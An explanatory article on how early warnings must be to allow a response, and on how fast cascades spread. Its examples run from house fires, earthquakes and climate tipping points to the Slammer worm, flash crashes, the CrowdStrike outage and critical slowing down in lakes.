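# Warning lead time, cascade speed and response time

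## When is a warning early enough to be useful?

A cascade is a failure or change that spreads through a connected system, with each affected part helping to affect the next. Blackouts spread this way across power grids, panic selling across markets and malicious software across computer networks. Some cascades finish in less than a second and others run for months. The people who run such systems rely on warnings. Much research examines how accurate those warnings are, but their timing matters as much. Even a correct warning is useful only if it comes early enough for people to act on it, and how early depends on what they plan to do.

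A house fire illustrates most of the problem. Fragility is how easily a disturbance of a given size would start a cascade. In a living room, it can build up for years as furniture accumulates, while everything looks normal. The trigger is the event that starts the cascade, such as a cigarette falling between two cushions. Fire spreads from the cushions to the curtains and the bookshelf, and heat radiating back from the walls and ceiling makes all of it burn faster. At flashover, the exposed surfaces reach ignition temperature at nearly the same moment and fire spreads through the whole room (US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Flashover*). Flashover is the room's tipping point, the threshold beyond which a system's own feedback carries it to a different state. *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues,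 2024) reports that such a change can be abrupt, and sometimes irreversible, even when outside conditions have shifted only gradually.

Lead time is the time between a warning and the moment the system crosses the threshold or the cascade starts. For a smoke alarm, it is the time from the first beep to flashover, when nearly everything in the room ignites. Response time also starts at the warning, but ends when an action has taken effect. In a fire, it includes waking up, ruling out a false alarm, finding the extinguisher and putting out the flames.

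Lead time can shrink even if the alarm doesn't change. NIST (2008) repeated tests from 1975–76, burning modern furniture in real houses. Flaming fires made conditions untenable after 3 minutes on average, compared with 17 in the older tests. The alarms were about as sensitive as the old ones, but the fires grew much faster. The newer tests also used stricter criteria for "untenable", which may explain some of the gap.

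### Forecasts and alarms

A smoke alarm sounds after a fire has started, while a forecast comes before the trigger and is based on past rates or some measure of fragility. For example, an inspector who finds bad wiring and a flat full of foam can say that a fire this year is likely, but not on which night. The US Geological Survey (USGS) makes the same distinction in *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities*. An earthquake early warning goes out once an earthquake has begun, while a forecast gives the probability of one, usually an aftershock, within a window of time.

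An alarm can still reach people before the harm does, because the harm takes time to travel. *Uttarakhand State Earthquake Early Warning System*, a case study from the Indian Himalaya, calculates lead time as the travel time of the damaging seismic wave minus the time the system needs to report it. To report an earthquake, the system must collect three seconds of data from at least four sensors, locate the earthquake, estimate its size and send out the decision. Lead time is negative for settlements near the epicentre, which lie in a blind zone where the shaking arrives before the alert. Other alarms also have blind zones, which are wider for faster cascades if the reporting time is the same.

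Tornado warnings show the limit of warning people only after a hazard is detected. In the United States, these warnings are based on radar signatures and spotter sightings that confirm a tornado is imminent or already on the ground. They give people about 15 minutes, according to *The Warn-on-Forecast System* by the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL). NSSL wants to increase that to an hour or more by basing warnings on forecasts of the storm, because average lead times under "warn-on-detection" have stopped improving, according to NSSL's *Warn-on-Forecast*. A better detector can shorten the delay between the first sign of a tornado and the warning, but the warning still can't come before there is something to detect.

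### The lead-time inequality

*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026), a review of early warnings for climate tipping points, defines lead time as t_tip − t_p, where t_p is when a forecaster issues a warning and t_tip is when the system first crosses its threshold. Two successive delays use up lead time. The decision delay, τ_dec, is the time taken to decide what to do, and the action delay, τ_act, is the time from that decision until it starts to take effect.

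A full count needs two more terms. People have to notice a warning before they can deliberate about it (τ_notice), and an action that has started to take effect may still need time to do enough (τ_work). A warning is then early enough to prevent the crossing only if

τ_notice + τ_dec + τ_act + τ_work ≤ t_tip − t_p

The left side is the response time. Fire engineers have long used the same comparison. Cooper (1981), in *Estimating Safe Available Egress Time From Fires*, computed the time between detection and hazardous conditions, and treated a space as safe if people can get out within that time. In the Fire Science Show podcast episode *Fire Fundamentals pt 5* (2024), David Purser, one of the creators of the "evacuation equation", divides the time people need into detection, alarm, a "pre-movement" period between hearing the alarm and setting off, and movement (with congestion).

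Each term on the left depends on the action and on who carries it out, so the point of no return, the last moment at which a given action can still prevent the outcome, differs between actions. It falls at t_tip − (τ_act + τ_work), which is later for the extinguisher in the hall than for the fire engine across town. The same alarm can be early enough for one person and too late for another. Du Plessis and colleagues therefore recommend a "dashboard" with settings for different decision-makers rather than a single alarm for everybody.

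The right side is hard to evaluate because nobody knows t_tip when the warning goes out. At best, a forecaster can say that the crossing will happen within some horizon Δ, so the lead time could be anything from zero to Δ. A forecast of "collapse within twenty years" could be correct and still leave only a week to respond. An institution that needs ten years to respond needs to know the probability that the crossing is more than ten years away, but Du Plessis and colleagues caution that extrapolating a trend in stability does not give the likely timing.

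A lead time observed under one set of conditions may not hold under another. Live Science's *Early warning indicator hidden within the Gulf Stream could signal the collapse* covers a 2026 study by van Westen and Dijkstra, in which the Gulf Stream shifted abruptly north 25 years before the Atlantic's large overturning current collapsed. Ben-Yami, a researcher quoted in the article, pointed out that the overturning current probably weakened more slowly in the study than it would under future warming, and that the 25 years could shrink to "almost nothing".

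The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds work on a warning system for the North Atlantic, changed its approach for similar reasons. According to its *From signals to decisions* (2026), conversations with people in government, finance and fisheries led it to shift its focus from when the ocean might tip to which decisions depend on that timing, and when the time to make them starts to run out. ARIA plans to try a first complete system on a real user's decision in late 2027, so this is still a design goal.

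### Averting the event or preparing for it

Du Plessis and colleagues distinguish mitigation, which is meant to prevent tipping, from adaptation, which is meant to limit the damage if it happens. In a house fire, smothering the burning cushion to prevent flashover is mitigation, and leaving the house in case flashover happens is adaptation.

To avert an event, people must act both early enough and strongly enough. A weak effort can use up resources and still fail, although it may postpone the crossing. Some systems can tolerate briefly crossing the threshold (a "safe overshoot"), which gives people a little longer to avert the event. People preparing for the event have until the harm arrives, so the same inequality applies with the arrival of the harm in place of t_tip. In the climate, serious effects may come well after the crossing. In a burning room, Cooper notes, people can no longer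 survive by the time flashover begins.

Nobody can stop a fault that is already slipping, so an earthquake warning can only give time to prepare. *Investigating the potential effectiveness of earthquake early warning across Europe* lists actions that people and machines can take in a few seconds. People can drop and take cover, operators can slow high-speed trains or shut off gas pipelines, and signals can keep vehicles off bridges. Preparing for one cascade can also avert another, since shutting off a pipeline may prevent a fire after the earthquake.

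Du Plessis and colleagues argue that if a measure costs nothing and helps no matter when tipping occurs, people should take it as insurance, without waiting for a warning. Sleeping with the bedroom door shut comes close, since it takes almost no effort and holds back smoke. Warnings are useful for actions that are too expensive to take all the time, such as stopping trains or emptying a building, but a false warning also does harm in those cases.

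### False alarms, misses and the need for a horizon

A false alarm is a warning or an automatic action in a case where no cascade would have occurred even without a response. In the record, a false alarm looks the same as a warning that people heeded in time to avert a cascade, because no cascade follows in either case. A miss is a cascade that arrives without a warning.

Most warning systems compare an indicator with a threshold, and setting the threshold means trading missed events against false alarms. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) describes the two extremes. A system that never predicts tipping misses every event, while one that always predicts it catches every event but gives a false alarm whenever no tipping occurs.

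Smoke alarms face the same trade-off. A more sensitive alarm catches a fire sooner but also sounds more often for cooking, and NIST's *Upgraded smoke alarm performance standards (2010s)* warns that frustrated homeowners then ignore or disable it, losing the lead time that the sensitivity was meant to provide. The revised US standards therefore test for both errors. An alarm must detect flaming and smouldering polyurethane foam, and it must stay silent while two frozen hamburger patties broil. When NIST put a group of older alarms through the new tests in 2016, none passed them all. The solution here was a better device, because changing the threshold on an old one would have reduced one error only by increasing the other.

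The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found that the US National Weather Service met its goal for tornado false alarms in 9 of 12 years but consistently missed its goals for lead time and the share of tornadoes detected. Those results don't show whether false alarms or missed tornadoes are more common. For earthquake alerts, Minson, Baltay and colleagues (2019) found in *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* that misses outnumber false alarms. Ground shaking varies so much from place to place that even a system with the right magnitude and location will often misjudge it. Which error people should prefer depends on how each would affect them.

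A miss can also leave people worse off than if they had no warning system. The University of Augsburg's *Do early warning signals lead to better decisions* summarises a theoretical model by Florian Diekert and colleagues, in which decision-makers harvest fish from a stock with an unknown tipping point. They receive a signal when an indicator passes a trigger value. Knowing that the system exists makes them more careful at first. If no signal comes, they take this as good news and may fish harder, and the overall risk of collapse can be higher than without the system.

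A forecaster must name a time horizon before anyone can count either error. The forecast "this ice sheet will collapse" can never be proved false, because the collapse could always come later. Ashwin and colleagues therefore fix a horizon Δ in advance and score the outcome as 1 if tipping happens between t_p and t_p + Δ, and 0 otherwise. Even with a horizon, a correct forecast may not show skill. USGS gives the example of predicting a magnitude 4 earthquake somewhere in the United States within 30 days, which always comes true.

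The test also has to include systems that did not collapse, because looking only at collapses doesn't show how often the same warning appears without one following. *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues, 2026) compared honeybee colonies that later collapsed with colonies that survived. The hives' temperature records did contain statistical signs of slowing recovery, which in theory may precede a collapse. But these signs only weakly separated the two groups, and a fall in average temperature separated them slightly better.

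An earlier warning gives people more time to respond but is usually less accurate. In the four model systems that *Ultra-Early Prediction of Tipping Points* (2026) examines, the predicted tipping time became accurate only once the lead time had dropped below a certain limit. To be useful, a warning's lead time must be at least as long as the response time but short enough for the forecast to be reliable. If the response takes longer than that limit, no warning can meet both conditions, and people must either respond faster or act without a reliable warning.

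### One warning, three cascades

Suppose a monitoring system gives a correct warning ten minutes before a cascade starts. Three responses are available: a switch that takes effect in one second, an on-call engineer who needs twenty minutes, and a committee that needs six weeks to put an emergency rule into effect. Each response begins when the warning arrives and stops the cascade completely once it takes effect. The numbers are invented.

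| | Switch (1 second) | Engineer (20 minutes) | Committee (6 weeks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade lasts 200 milliseconds | Prevents it | Too late by almost 10 minutes | Too late by weeks |
| Cascade lasts 5 minutes | Prevents it | Too late by 5 minutes | Too late by weeks |
| Cascade lasts 3 months | Prevents it | Stops it 10 minutes in | Stops it just before halfway |

A responder can prevent the cascade only if their response time is shorter than the lead time, however long the cascade lasts. A ten-minute lead time is therefore enough for a response that takes a second, but not for one that takes twenty minutes. A response that comes too late to prevent the cascade can still interrupt it if the response time is shorter than the lead time plus the cascade's duration. For the engineer and the committee, only the three-month cascade lasts long enough.

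The switch also leaves nine minutes and 59 seconds to spare. Someone could spend most of that time checking whether the warning is false before acting. So a person can make a considered decision about a 200-millisecond cascade if the warning comes before the cascade starts.

If there is no forecast and the alarm sounds only when the cascade begins, the switch acts 0.8 seconds after the fastest cascade has finished, but it still cuts off the five-minute cascade after one second. The change makes little difference to the committee, which loses ten minutes out of some 60,000.

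How many parts the committee saves by stopping a three-month cascade near the halfway mark depends on how the cascade grows. If the number of failed parts doubles every week for thirteen weeks, fewer than one in a hundred of the eventual total have failed by the end of week six, so the committee saves nearly all of them. The committee's rule saves few parts if most of the spreading happens in the first few days.

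## How fast do cascades spread, and can they be slowed?

Once a cascade is under way, the harm it does before anyone can respond depends on how fast it grows. Early on, nearly every part of the system is still unaffected, so each affected part finds new ones to affect at a steady rate, and the total doubles at regular intervals. If a cascade starts with N0 affected parts and has a doubling time d, the number of affected parts after a time t is

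N(t) = N0 · 2^(t/d)

Solving for t gives the time the cascade needs to reach N* parts:

t = d · log2(N*/N0)

The logarithm is the number of doublings. A cascade takes about ten doublings to grow from 1 affected part to 1,000, and ten more to reach a million. Size therefore gives a system little protection, since doubling the system's size adds only one doubling time to the spread.

### The Slammer worm

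A worm is a program that copies itself between computers on a network without anyone opening a file. Slammer, also called Sapphire, began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) estimated that the number of infected computers doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second, during the first minute. They recorded about 75,000 infected addresses, which they treated as a minimum.

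With these figures, one infected host becomes 75,000 in 8.5 · log2(75,000) ≈ 138 seconds if nothing limits growth. If a response takes effect after 30 seconds, about 12 hosts are already infected, or between 9 and 16 given the uncertainty in the doubling time. After one minute the number is about 130, and after two minutes it is nearly 18,000.

Twelve infected hosts are hard to notice. Each sent about 4,000 scans a second to random internet addresses, so a monitored network of 65,000 addresses would have received roughly eight scans in the first 30 seconds. To respond within those 30 seconds, a defence would have had to recognise a new worm from those few packets.

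Slammer owed its speed to its small size. Code Red, a worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each address and wait for an answer, and its doubling time was about 37 minutes. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet and needed no answer, so an infected computer could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The doubling time follows from the scanning rate. There are 2^32 possible addresses (about 4.3 billion), and if V of them belong to vulnerable hosts, a random scan finds one with probability V/2^32. For a worm that sends r scans per second from each host, this gives

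d = ln 2 · 2^32 / (r · V)

If each infected host sends r = 4,000 scans a second and V = 75,000 hosts are vulnerable, the doubling time d is 9.9 seconds, a little above the measured value. Having somewhat more vulnerable hosts than the monitors recorded would explain the gap. A computer with a 100-megabit connection could in principle have sent 30,000 scans a second, and if every host had done so, the doubling time would have been 1.3 seconds.

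The real outbreak soon fell behind the exponential curve. As a worm runs out of new targets, more of its scans reach hosts it has already infected, and growth flattens into an S-shaped (logistic) curve. This effect alone would have delayed 90% infection only to about 165 seconds. Slammer also used up the bandwidth in large parts of the network, so its scanning peaked after about three minutes at 55 million scans a second, or about 730 per host if all 75,000 were infected by then. Some networks shut down altogether. Moore and colleagues estimated that the worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable hosts within ten minutes.

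Nobody knows the worm's exact growth curve. A mistake in its random number generator kept many copies from ever scanning the monitored addresses, so the researchers inferred its growth from scanning rates instead of counting infected hosts. Their best monitor also failed temporarily after two minutes and 40 seconds.

Network administrators reacted quickly by human standards. Within an hour, many sites were blocking the port that Slammer used. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that this relieved the congested networks but did not limit the spread, because the worm had infected almost every susceptible host long before the first filters went up. Slammer was also unusually easy to filter, since little legitimate traffic used that port. If it had used the port for ordinary web pages, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm.

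### How quickly would a defence have to act?

Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, used simulations to find out how fast an automatic defence must be. They modelled a worm like Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable hosts and each infected host scanning ten times per second, and counted infections after 24 hours. They measured reaction time from when a host is infected until the defence acts on it, so it includes detection. After four hours the average simulated outbreak had reached 55% of vulnerable hosts, but some had reached 80% because the worm happened to find targets early. To allow for this variation, they report reaction times short enough to work in 95 out of 100 outbreaks.

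One defence, a blacklist that blocks all traffic from each host known to be infected, held the worm to 1% of hosts if the reaction time was under 20 minutes. An infected host also needed about 20 minutes, on average, to find a new victim (2^32 divided by 10 · 360,000 is about 1,200 seconds). The outbreak dies out only if the blacklist cuts off hosts sooner than that, so that each one infects fewer than one other on average.

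The other defence was content filtering, which blocks any packet that contains the worm's code. A single signature is enough to stop every copy, so the time available to react rose to two hours. Faster worms left much less time. At 100 scans a second, holding infections to 10% of hosts required a reaction within 3 minutes for blacklisting and 18 minutes for filtering. (The paper also gives the 18-minute figure for a 1% limit, but 10% fits the growth formula better.) At 1,000 scans a second, even filtering had to start within two minutes.

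The simulated worm spread faster than the real Code Red, on which it was modeled. At ten scans a second, its doubling time would be about 14 minutes, compared with the 37 minutes measured for Code Red. Defenders would therefore have had more time against the real Code Red, but far less against Slammer. Since the doubling time depends only on the product of the scanning rate and the number of vulnerable hosts, Slammer's early growth corresponds to about 830 scans a second in the simulated population. At that rate, a filter would have needed to be working everywhere within roughly two and a half minutes.

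A response can satisfy the lead-time inequality and still fail because it doesn't reach enough of the system. When Moore and colleagues put filters only at the 100 best-connected networks, the filters covered about 99% of the paths between vulnerable hosts. Even with a reaction time below one second, a worm sending 100 scans a second still reached at least 18% of hosts by spreading along the paths without filters. Filters at the edge of half of all customer networks, more than 5,000 of them, could not hold even the Code Red-like worm to 10% of hosts.

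Both defences can also block legitimate traffic. If a detector that feeds a blacklist mistakes a healthy computer for an infected one, that computer will be cut off. Filtering is less likely to make this kind of error if the signature is well chosen, but it would lose its advantage over a blacklist against a worm that rewrites its own code for each copy.

### Are sub-second price jumps cascades?

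Some price moves in financial markets finish in less time than Slammer took to double. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, found 18,520 such crashes and spikes in share prices between 2006 and 2011. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8% in less than 1.5 seconds, with the price ticking down at least ten times without ticking up. A spike was an equivalent rise. One of the crashes they show lasted 25 milliseconds.

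Johnson and colleagues argue that machines alone drive the fastest price jumps. Even a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that the king is in checkmate, and the statistics of the jumps change at about that timescale. The sizes of jumps that last longer than a second fit a power law (a distribution in which large jumps are rare but not vanishingly rare), but the fit fails once shorter jumps are included. In their model, very fast algorithms have time only for simple rules, so there are fewer strategies than traders. Many algorithms therefore follow the same rule and trade in the same direction at once, which makes the price jump.

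If so, the jumps happen when many machines rush to trade in the same direction at once. But the data include only prices, not who traded or why, and Johnson and colleagues accept that other explanations might fit.

A simpler explanation is one large order. An exchange keeps an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. A big market order to sell takes the best offer to buy, then the next best, and so on down the list. If there are gaps in the list, the price falls a long way in a few milliseconds without anyone reacting.

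Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018), in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, looked for such orders in 5,529 events from 2007 and 2008, using nearly the same definition. For each event, they measured the largest single step in the best available price. They conclude that one order accounted for most of the price change in at least 60% of events. In their detailed figures, one order moved the price by 0.5% or more in 60% of spikes and a slightly lower 57% of crashes. One order was enough to meet the 0.8% criterion by itself in 45% of spikes and 40% of crashes. Golub, Keane and Poon had reached a similar view in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), tracing most of these events to "intermarket sweep orders", which an exchange may execute at once without checking for better prices elsewhere.

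Braun and colleagues' timestamps were accurate only to the second, which is coarse for events this short. *Ultrafast Extreme Events* (Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr, 2025) repeated the analysis with much finer data for 100 heavily traded US shares in each of two later years, and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The rise is weak evidence of a general market trend, because 444 of the 2021 events occurred in American Airlines shares on a single day, during that January's short squeeze. The pattern within the events stayed stable, with the largest single step exceeding 0.5% in 40% to 62% of cases across all the years studied.

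Large steps also tended to go with small trading volumes, and the gap between the best buying and selling prices widened before an event began. Henrichs and colleagues infer that the usual cause is a brief shortage of standing offers after traders cancel them, and that no chain of rapid reactions is needed. They couldn't observe the cancellations because they had no access to the full order book. If algorithms cancel because other algorithms are cancelling, the shortage itself could be a small cascade, and researchers could not detect it from price data alone.

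Studies that distinguish between traders find some feedback. Desagre, Laly and Petitjean (2025), in *Revisiting the trading activity of high-frequency trading firms around ultra-fast flash events*, found no evidence that high-frequency traders start these shocks, but found that these traders make the shocks worse by trading in the same direction. They also warn that the results depend heavily on how a researcher defines an event. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority examined larger "mini flash crashes" in British shares in 2014 and 2015. The firms that appeared to drive those moves mostly traded on behalf of clients, and some had technology similar in speed to that of high-frequency traders.

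A large proportion of sub-second jumps are probably not cascades, because a single order runs through a thin order book and no affected part goes on to affect another. A jump is more plausibly part of a cascade when it sets off jumps in other shares. Braun and colleagues found that only about 9% of the seconds with any events had more than one. The highest count in one second was eight, all of them crashes in the share prices of energy companies.

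In *Riding Wavelets*, Aubrun, Morel and colleagues (2024) studied this kind of spread on a slower scale, using minute-by-minute price jumps in 301 US shares from 2015 to 2022. Of 37,452 jumps, 16,127 happened in the same minute as a jump in at least one other share. Only about 4.3% of all jumps came within three minutes of a relevant news item. The number of shares in these joint jumps followed a power law close to what a branching process produces when each jump sets off, on average, about one more. In such a process, most chains die out quickly and a few become very large. Aubrun and colleagues suggest that traders sometimes treat an unexplained jump in one share as news about the rest.

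Their evidence for contagion is indirect, because minute-by-minute data can't show which share moved first. News can also be missing from the database. The largest joint jump they kept, involving 248 shares, came as Nancy Pelosi announced an impeachment inquiry into President Trump in September 2019, so it had a common cause and was not a cascade.

Many of the sub-second jumps also reverse on their own. In the 2007–08 data, about a quarter had almost recovered after a single trade. But fewer than 40% recovered fully within the next 100 trades, and around 30% regained less than a fifth of the move. For the later years, Henrichs and colleagues found that the first 50 to 100 trades usually determine whether a price will recover. Automatically halting trading after every jump would therefore often stop the market for a single order whose effect was already fading.

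### Throttles and patches

If nobody can respond fast enough, the alternative is to slow the cascade. To have only 1,000 hosts infected when a response comes after five minutes, the doubling time must be 300 / log2(1,000) ≈ 30 seconds, about three and a half times Slammer's. The table applies the growth formula to three doubling times, starting from one infected host in a population of 75,000.

| Response takes effect after | Doubling every 8.5 s (Slammer) | Doubling every 30 s | Doubling every 85 s |
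|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 hosts | 2 | 1 |
| 2 minutes | 17,800 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 minutes | nearly all | 1,000 | 12 |
| 10 minutes | nearly all | nearly all | 130 |
| 1 hour | nearly all | nearly all | nearly all |

One way to slow a worm is a connection throttle, which limits how often a computer may contact addresses it hasn't contacted before. Worms do this constantly, but most ordinary programs do it rarely. *Internet Quarantine* reports that throttles on every computer could slow a worm by up to ten times, though its growth would still be exponential. A tenfold slowdown would have increased Slammer's doubling time to 85 seconds and its time to reach 75,000 hosts from 138 seconds to 23 minutes. That would have been ample time for an automatic filter to respond, but too little for administrators who needed up to an hour.

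The benefit shrinks quickly if some computers have no throttle. If half of the vulnerable computers had a throttle that cut their scanning tenfold, the average scanning rate would fall by only 45% and the doubling time would rise to about 15 seconds. About 80% of them would need throttles to raise the doubling time to 30 seconds. Each computer's owner has to put up with the drawbacks, mainly delays for legitimate programs that contact many new addresses in a short time, while most of the benefit goes to others.

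Patching a computer protects it and also slows the worm's spread to others, because each random scan is less likely to find a vulnerable host. The formula for d shows that halving the number of vulnerable hosts doubles the doubling time. Patching 72% of them would have lengthened Slammer's doubling time to 30 seconds and left fewer hosts to infect. Microsoft had released the patch in July 2002, six months before the outbreak. However, patching takes staff time and interrupts services, and the patch may be faulty.

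### Trading in batches

Most exchanges match each order as soon as it arrives. A trader who reacts a few microseconds before the others can profit, so firms spend heavily on speed. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) recounts that the economist Eric Budish and colleagues proposed in 2015 to replace continuous trading with frequent auctions, held for example every tenth of a second. The exchange would collect the orders that arrive in each interval, treat them as simultaneous and execute them at one price. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that arriving a microsecond earlier would then bring no advantage, and traders would have to compete on price.

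Budish and colleagues proposed batch auctions to end a wasteful race for speed, but the auctions also limit how fast algorithms can react to one another. Nobody can respond to a trade until the next auction, so with ten auctions a second, a chain of ten reactions takes about a second instead of a few milliseconds. A person would still be too slow to interrupt it, but an exchange's automatic checks would have more time. Batch auctions might also reduce price jumps caused by a momentary lack of offers, because an order can match any offer collected for the auction, not only those present when it arrives.

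Some theoretical work supports a link between speed and fragility. In the model from *Liquidity Effects of Trading Frequency* (2015), when trading is very frequent, even a slight expectation that prices will drift one way can lead traders to withdraw their offers, although they still have plenty to trade.

*From Walras' auctioneer to continuous time double auctions* (2015) disputes that short intervals between batch auctions would make markets much more stable. In its model, auctions soften the effect of an order worth 1% to 10% of a day's trading only if they are five minutes to an hour apart. Intervals of a tenth of a second or a second do very little. This objection is persuasive for large sales that push a price down over minutes or hours, but less so for sub-second jumps, where Henrichs and colleagues found that the biggest steps tended to involve little volume. No study here directly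 tests whether batch auctions would prevent those jumps.

Traders have to wait for each auction and can't be sure that an order will go through in it, and *Comparing Market Mechanism Efficiencies* (2026) counts both the delay and the uncertainty as losses to them. Longer intervals between auctions let prices become outdated, while very short ones leave the fastest firms some of their old advantage, so total losses are lowest at an intermediate interval. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) describes a study that used real data from the German electricity market to estimate the effects of replacing continuous trading with auctions. The study estimated that volume would fall, but prices would be less noisy and trading would cost less.

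*Minimalist Market Design* (2024) notes that the major exchanges have not adopted the proposal. In Europe, periodic auctions have gained market share since 2018, but they run alongside continuous trading, where a fast chain of reactions can still occur, much as a worm can still spread through computers without throttles. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds. This reduces the advantage of being fast, but it would add only 3.5 milliseconds to a chain of ten reactions.

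### Staged releases and the CrowdStrike outage

Software updates, including faulty ones, can reach millions of computers within minutes. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a defective configuration file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. The file made Falcon read memory it had no access to, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft's estimate. Withdrawing the file didn't repair the many computers that crashed again each time they started, so technicians had to delete it from each machine individually.

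The computers crashed because they had all received the same file from the same company. No crash caused another, so the crashes themselves were not a cascade. The growth formula doesn't apply to this kind of failure, which has no doubling time to lengthen and can hit every connected machine almost at once. The cascade came next, as airlines, hospitals and banks lost computers that they and their customers depended on.

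In a staged release, a company sends an update to a small group first, waits, and then sends it to larger and larger groups. If the first group crashes, the warning lead time is the time left until the next stage, and the company must notice the fault and stop the release before then. If CrowdStrike had started with a random 1% of the same computers and waited two hours, its 78-minute response would have been fast enough, and about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

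CrowdStrike already let customers delay new versions of the Falcon program, but files of this type went to everyone at once. In its review of the outage, the company promised to release them in stages too, starting with a small test group. This defect would have been easy to catch that way because it crashed machines immediately. A fault that appears only after a week, or only on computers unlike those in the first group, would pass through a two-hour stage unnoticed.

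CrowdStrike sent these files quickly to help Falcon detect new methods of attack. Sending them in stages leaves the later groups without that protection while they wait. During a two-hour wait, a worm as slow as Code Red would double just over three times, to about nine times as many infected computers. An outbreak as fast as Slammer's would be over before the second group received anything.

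## How much warning does slowly building fragility give?

Throttles, batch auctions and staged releases gain seconds, minutes or hours. To gain months or years, people have to notice that a system is becoming fragile before anything triggers a cascade. That is difficult because a system's everyday state may hardly change as it approaches a tipping point. However, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed evidence that the system often takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it gets closer to that point.

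### Why recovery slows down

Near an equilibrium, a small disturbance shrinks at a rate proportional to its size. After time t, a fraction e^(−αt) of it remains, where α is the recovery rate. If α is 1 per week, half the disturbance disappears in about five days. If α is 0.25 per week, that takes nearly three weeks.

Scheffer and colleagues use a simple model to show why α falls as a tipping point approaches:

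dx/dt = c(x − a)(x − b), with a < b

Here x is the state of the system, for example the amount of algae in a lake, and c is a positive constant. The system is at rest at both a and b, but only a is stable. If something pushes x a little way from a, it returns. If something pushes x past b, the system's own feedback carries it away. To find the recovery rate, set x = a + e, where e is a small disturbance. Then de/dt ≈ −c(b − a)e, so

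α = c(b − a)

The gap b − a is the size of the push needed to tip the system, so it measures how robust the system is. As outside conditions move b towards a, the gap and the recovery rate α shrink together, and both reach zero at the tipping point. This fall in α is called critical slowing down. In more realistic models, α is not always proportional to the gap, but it still falls as the gap narrows.

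The most direct way to measure α is to disturb the system slightly and time its recovery. Few people can do that to a fishery or a climate, but natural disturbances arrive all the time, and they leave traces in ordinary records. Suppose random shocks of strength σ arrive continuously. Successive measurements a time Δt apart then have a correlation of

e^(−αΔt)

because that is the fraction of any deviation that survives from one measurement to the next. The variance, which measures how widely the system fluctuates, settles at

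σ²/(2α)

because shocks add σ² to the variance per unit of time, while recovery removes 2α times the variance. The slower the recovery, the more the shocks pile up.

| Recovery rate α | Time to halve a disturbance | Correlation (Δt = 1) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.37 | 0.5σ² |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.61 | σ² |
| 0.25 | 2.8 | 0.78 | 2σ² |
| 0.1 | 6.9 | 0.90 | 5σ² |

As α falls from 1 to 0.25, the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.78 and the variance quadruples. How much the variance grows depends on how the shocks arrive. For a system that receives one shock per measurement interval, Scheffer and colleagues derive a variance of σ²/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation. In that case, the same fall in α multiplies the variance by only 2.2.

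Estimating these quantities takes time. A standard approximation for the typical error in a correlation estimated from n measurements is √((1 − r²)/n), where r is the true correlation. If r is 0.37, the error is about 0.2 with 20 measurements, so even a large rise could be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100 measurements, the error falls to about 0.09. But 100 weekly measurements take almost two years, and the result describes the average recovery rate over that period rather than the rate at the end.

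### When the theory applies

The formulas assume that conditions change slowly compared with the system's recovery. This assumption always fails close to the tipping point, because the recovery time grows without limit while conditions keep changing.

They also assume that shocks are small and stay about equally strong. In the example above, the gap b − a shrinks to a quarter of its width while the standard deviation of the fluctuations doubles. A gap that started eight standard deviations wide is then one standard deviation wide, so an ordinary fluctuation can easily push the system across it before α reaches zero.

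Finally, the threshold has to be one where the recovery rate falls to zero. The standard example is a fold, where a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and disappear. Proverbio and colleagues list several abrupt changes for which the theory predicts no slowing down, including those caused by a sudden shock, large random fluctuations or conditions that change too quickly for the system to keep up. Scheffer and colleagues point out that recovery can also slow down before a threshold that leads to no catastrophic shift, so even real slowing doesn't show that the coming change will be abrupt.

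### Tests in lakes and beehives

By 2009, researchers had confirmed critical slowing down in controlled experiments with lasers and neurons. Carpenter, Cole and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, looked for it in a whole lake that they deliberately destabilised. Small plankton-eating fish dominated the lake, which also held 39 adult largemouth bass that prey on them. The researchers added 12 more bass in July 2008 and 30 in the summer of 2009. The bass then produced an estimated 1,281 young that year. As bass ate the small fish or drove them into hiding, larger zooplankton spread and grazed on the algae, whose numbers began to fluctuate. A neighbouring lake, where bass already dominated, served as a comparison.

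Floating sensors measured chlorophyll, a proxy for algae, every five minutes during three summers. The researchers calculated each indicator from the previous 28 days of daily values. In July 2009 the estimated recovery rate in the altered lake fell close to zero, and for much of that summer variance was far higher than in the neighbouring lake. By mid-August 2010 the two lakes had similar numbers of small fish and amounts of plankton. Carpenter and colleagues therefore report warning signals more than a year before the transition was complete.

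That year runs to the end of the change, whereas lead time usually means the time until a threshold is crossed. The food web was already reorganising when the signals appeared, and nobody knows when it reached the point at which the reorganisation would have continued even if no more bass were added. The lead time could have been much shorter than a year, or negative if the food web passed that point before the signals appeared.

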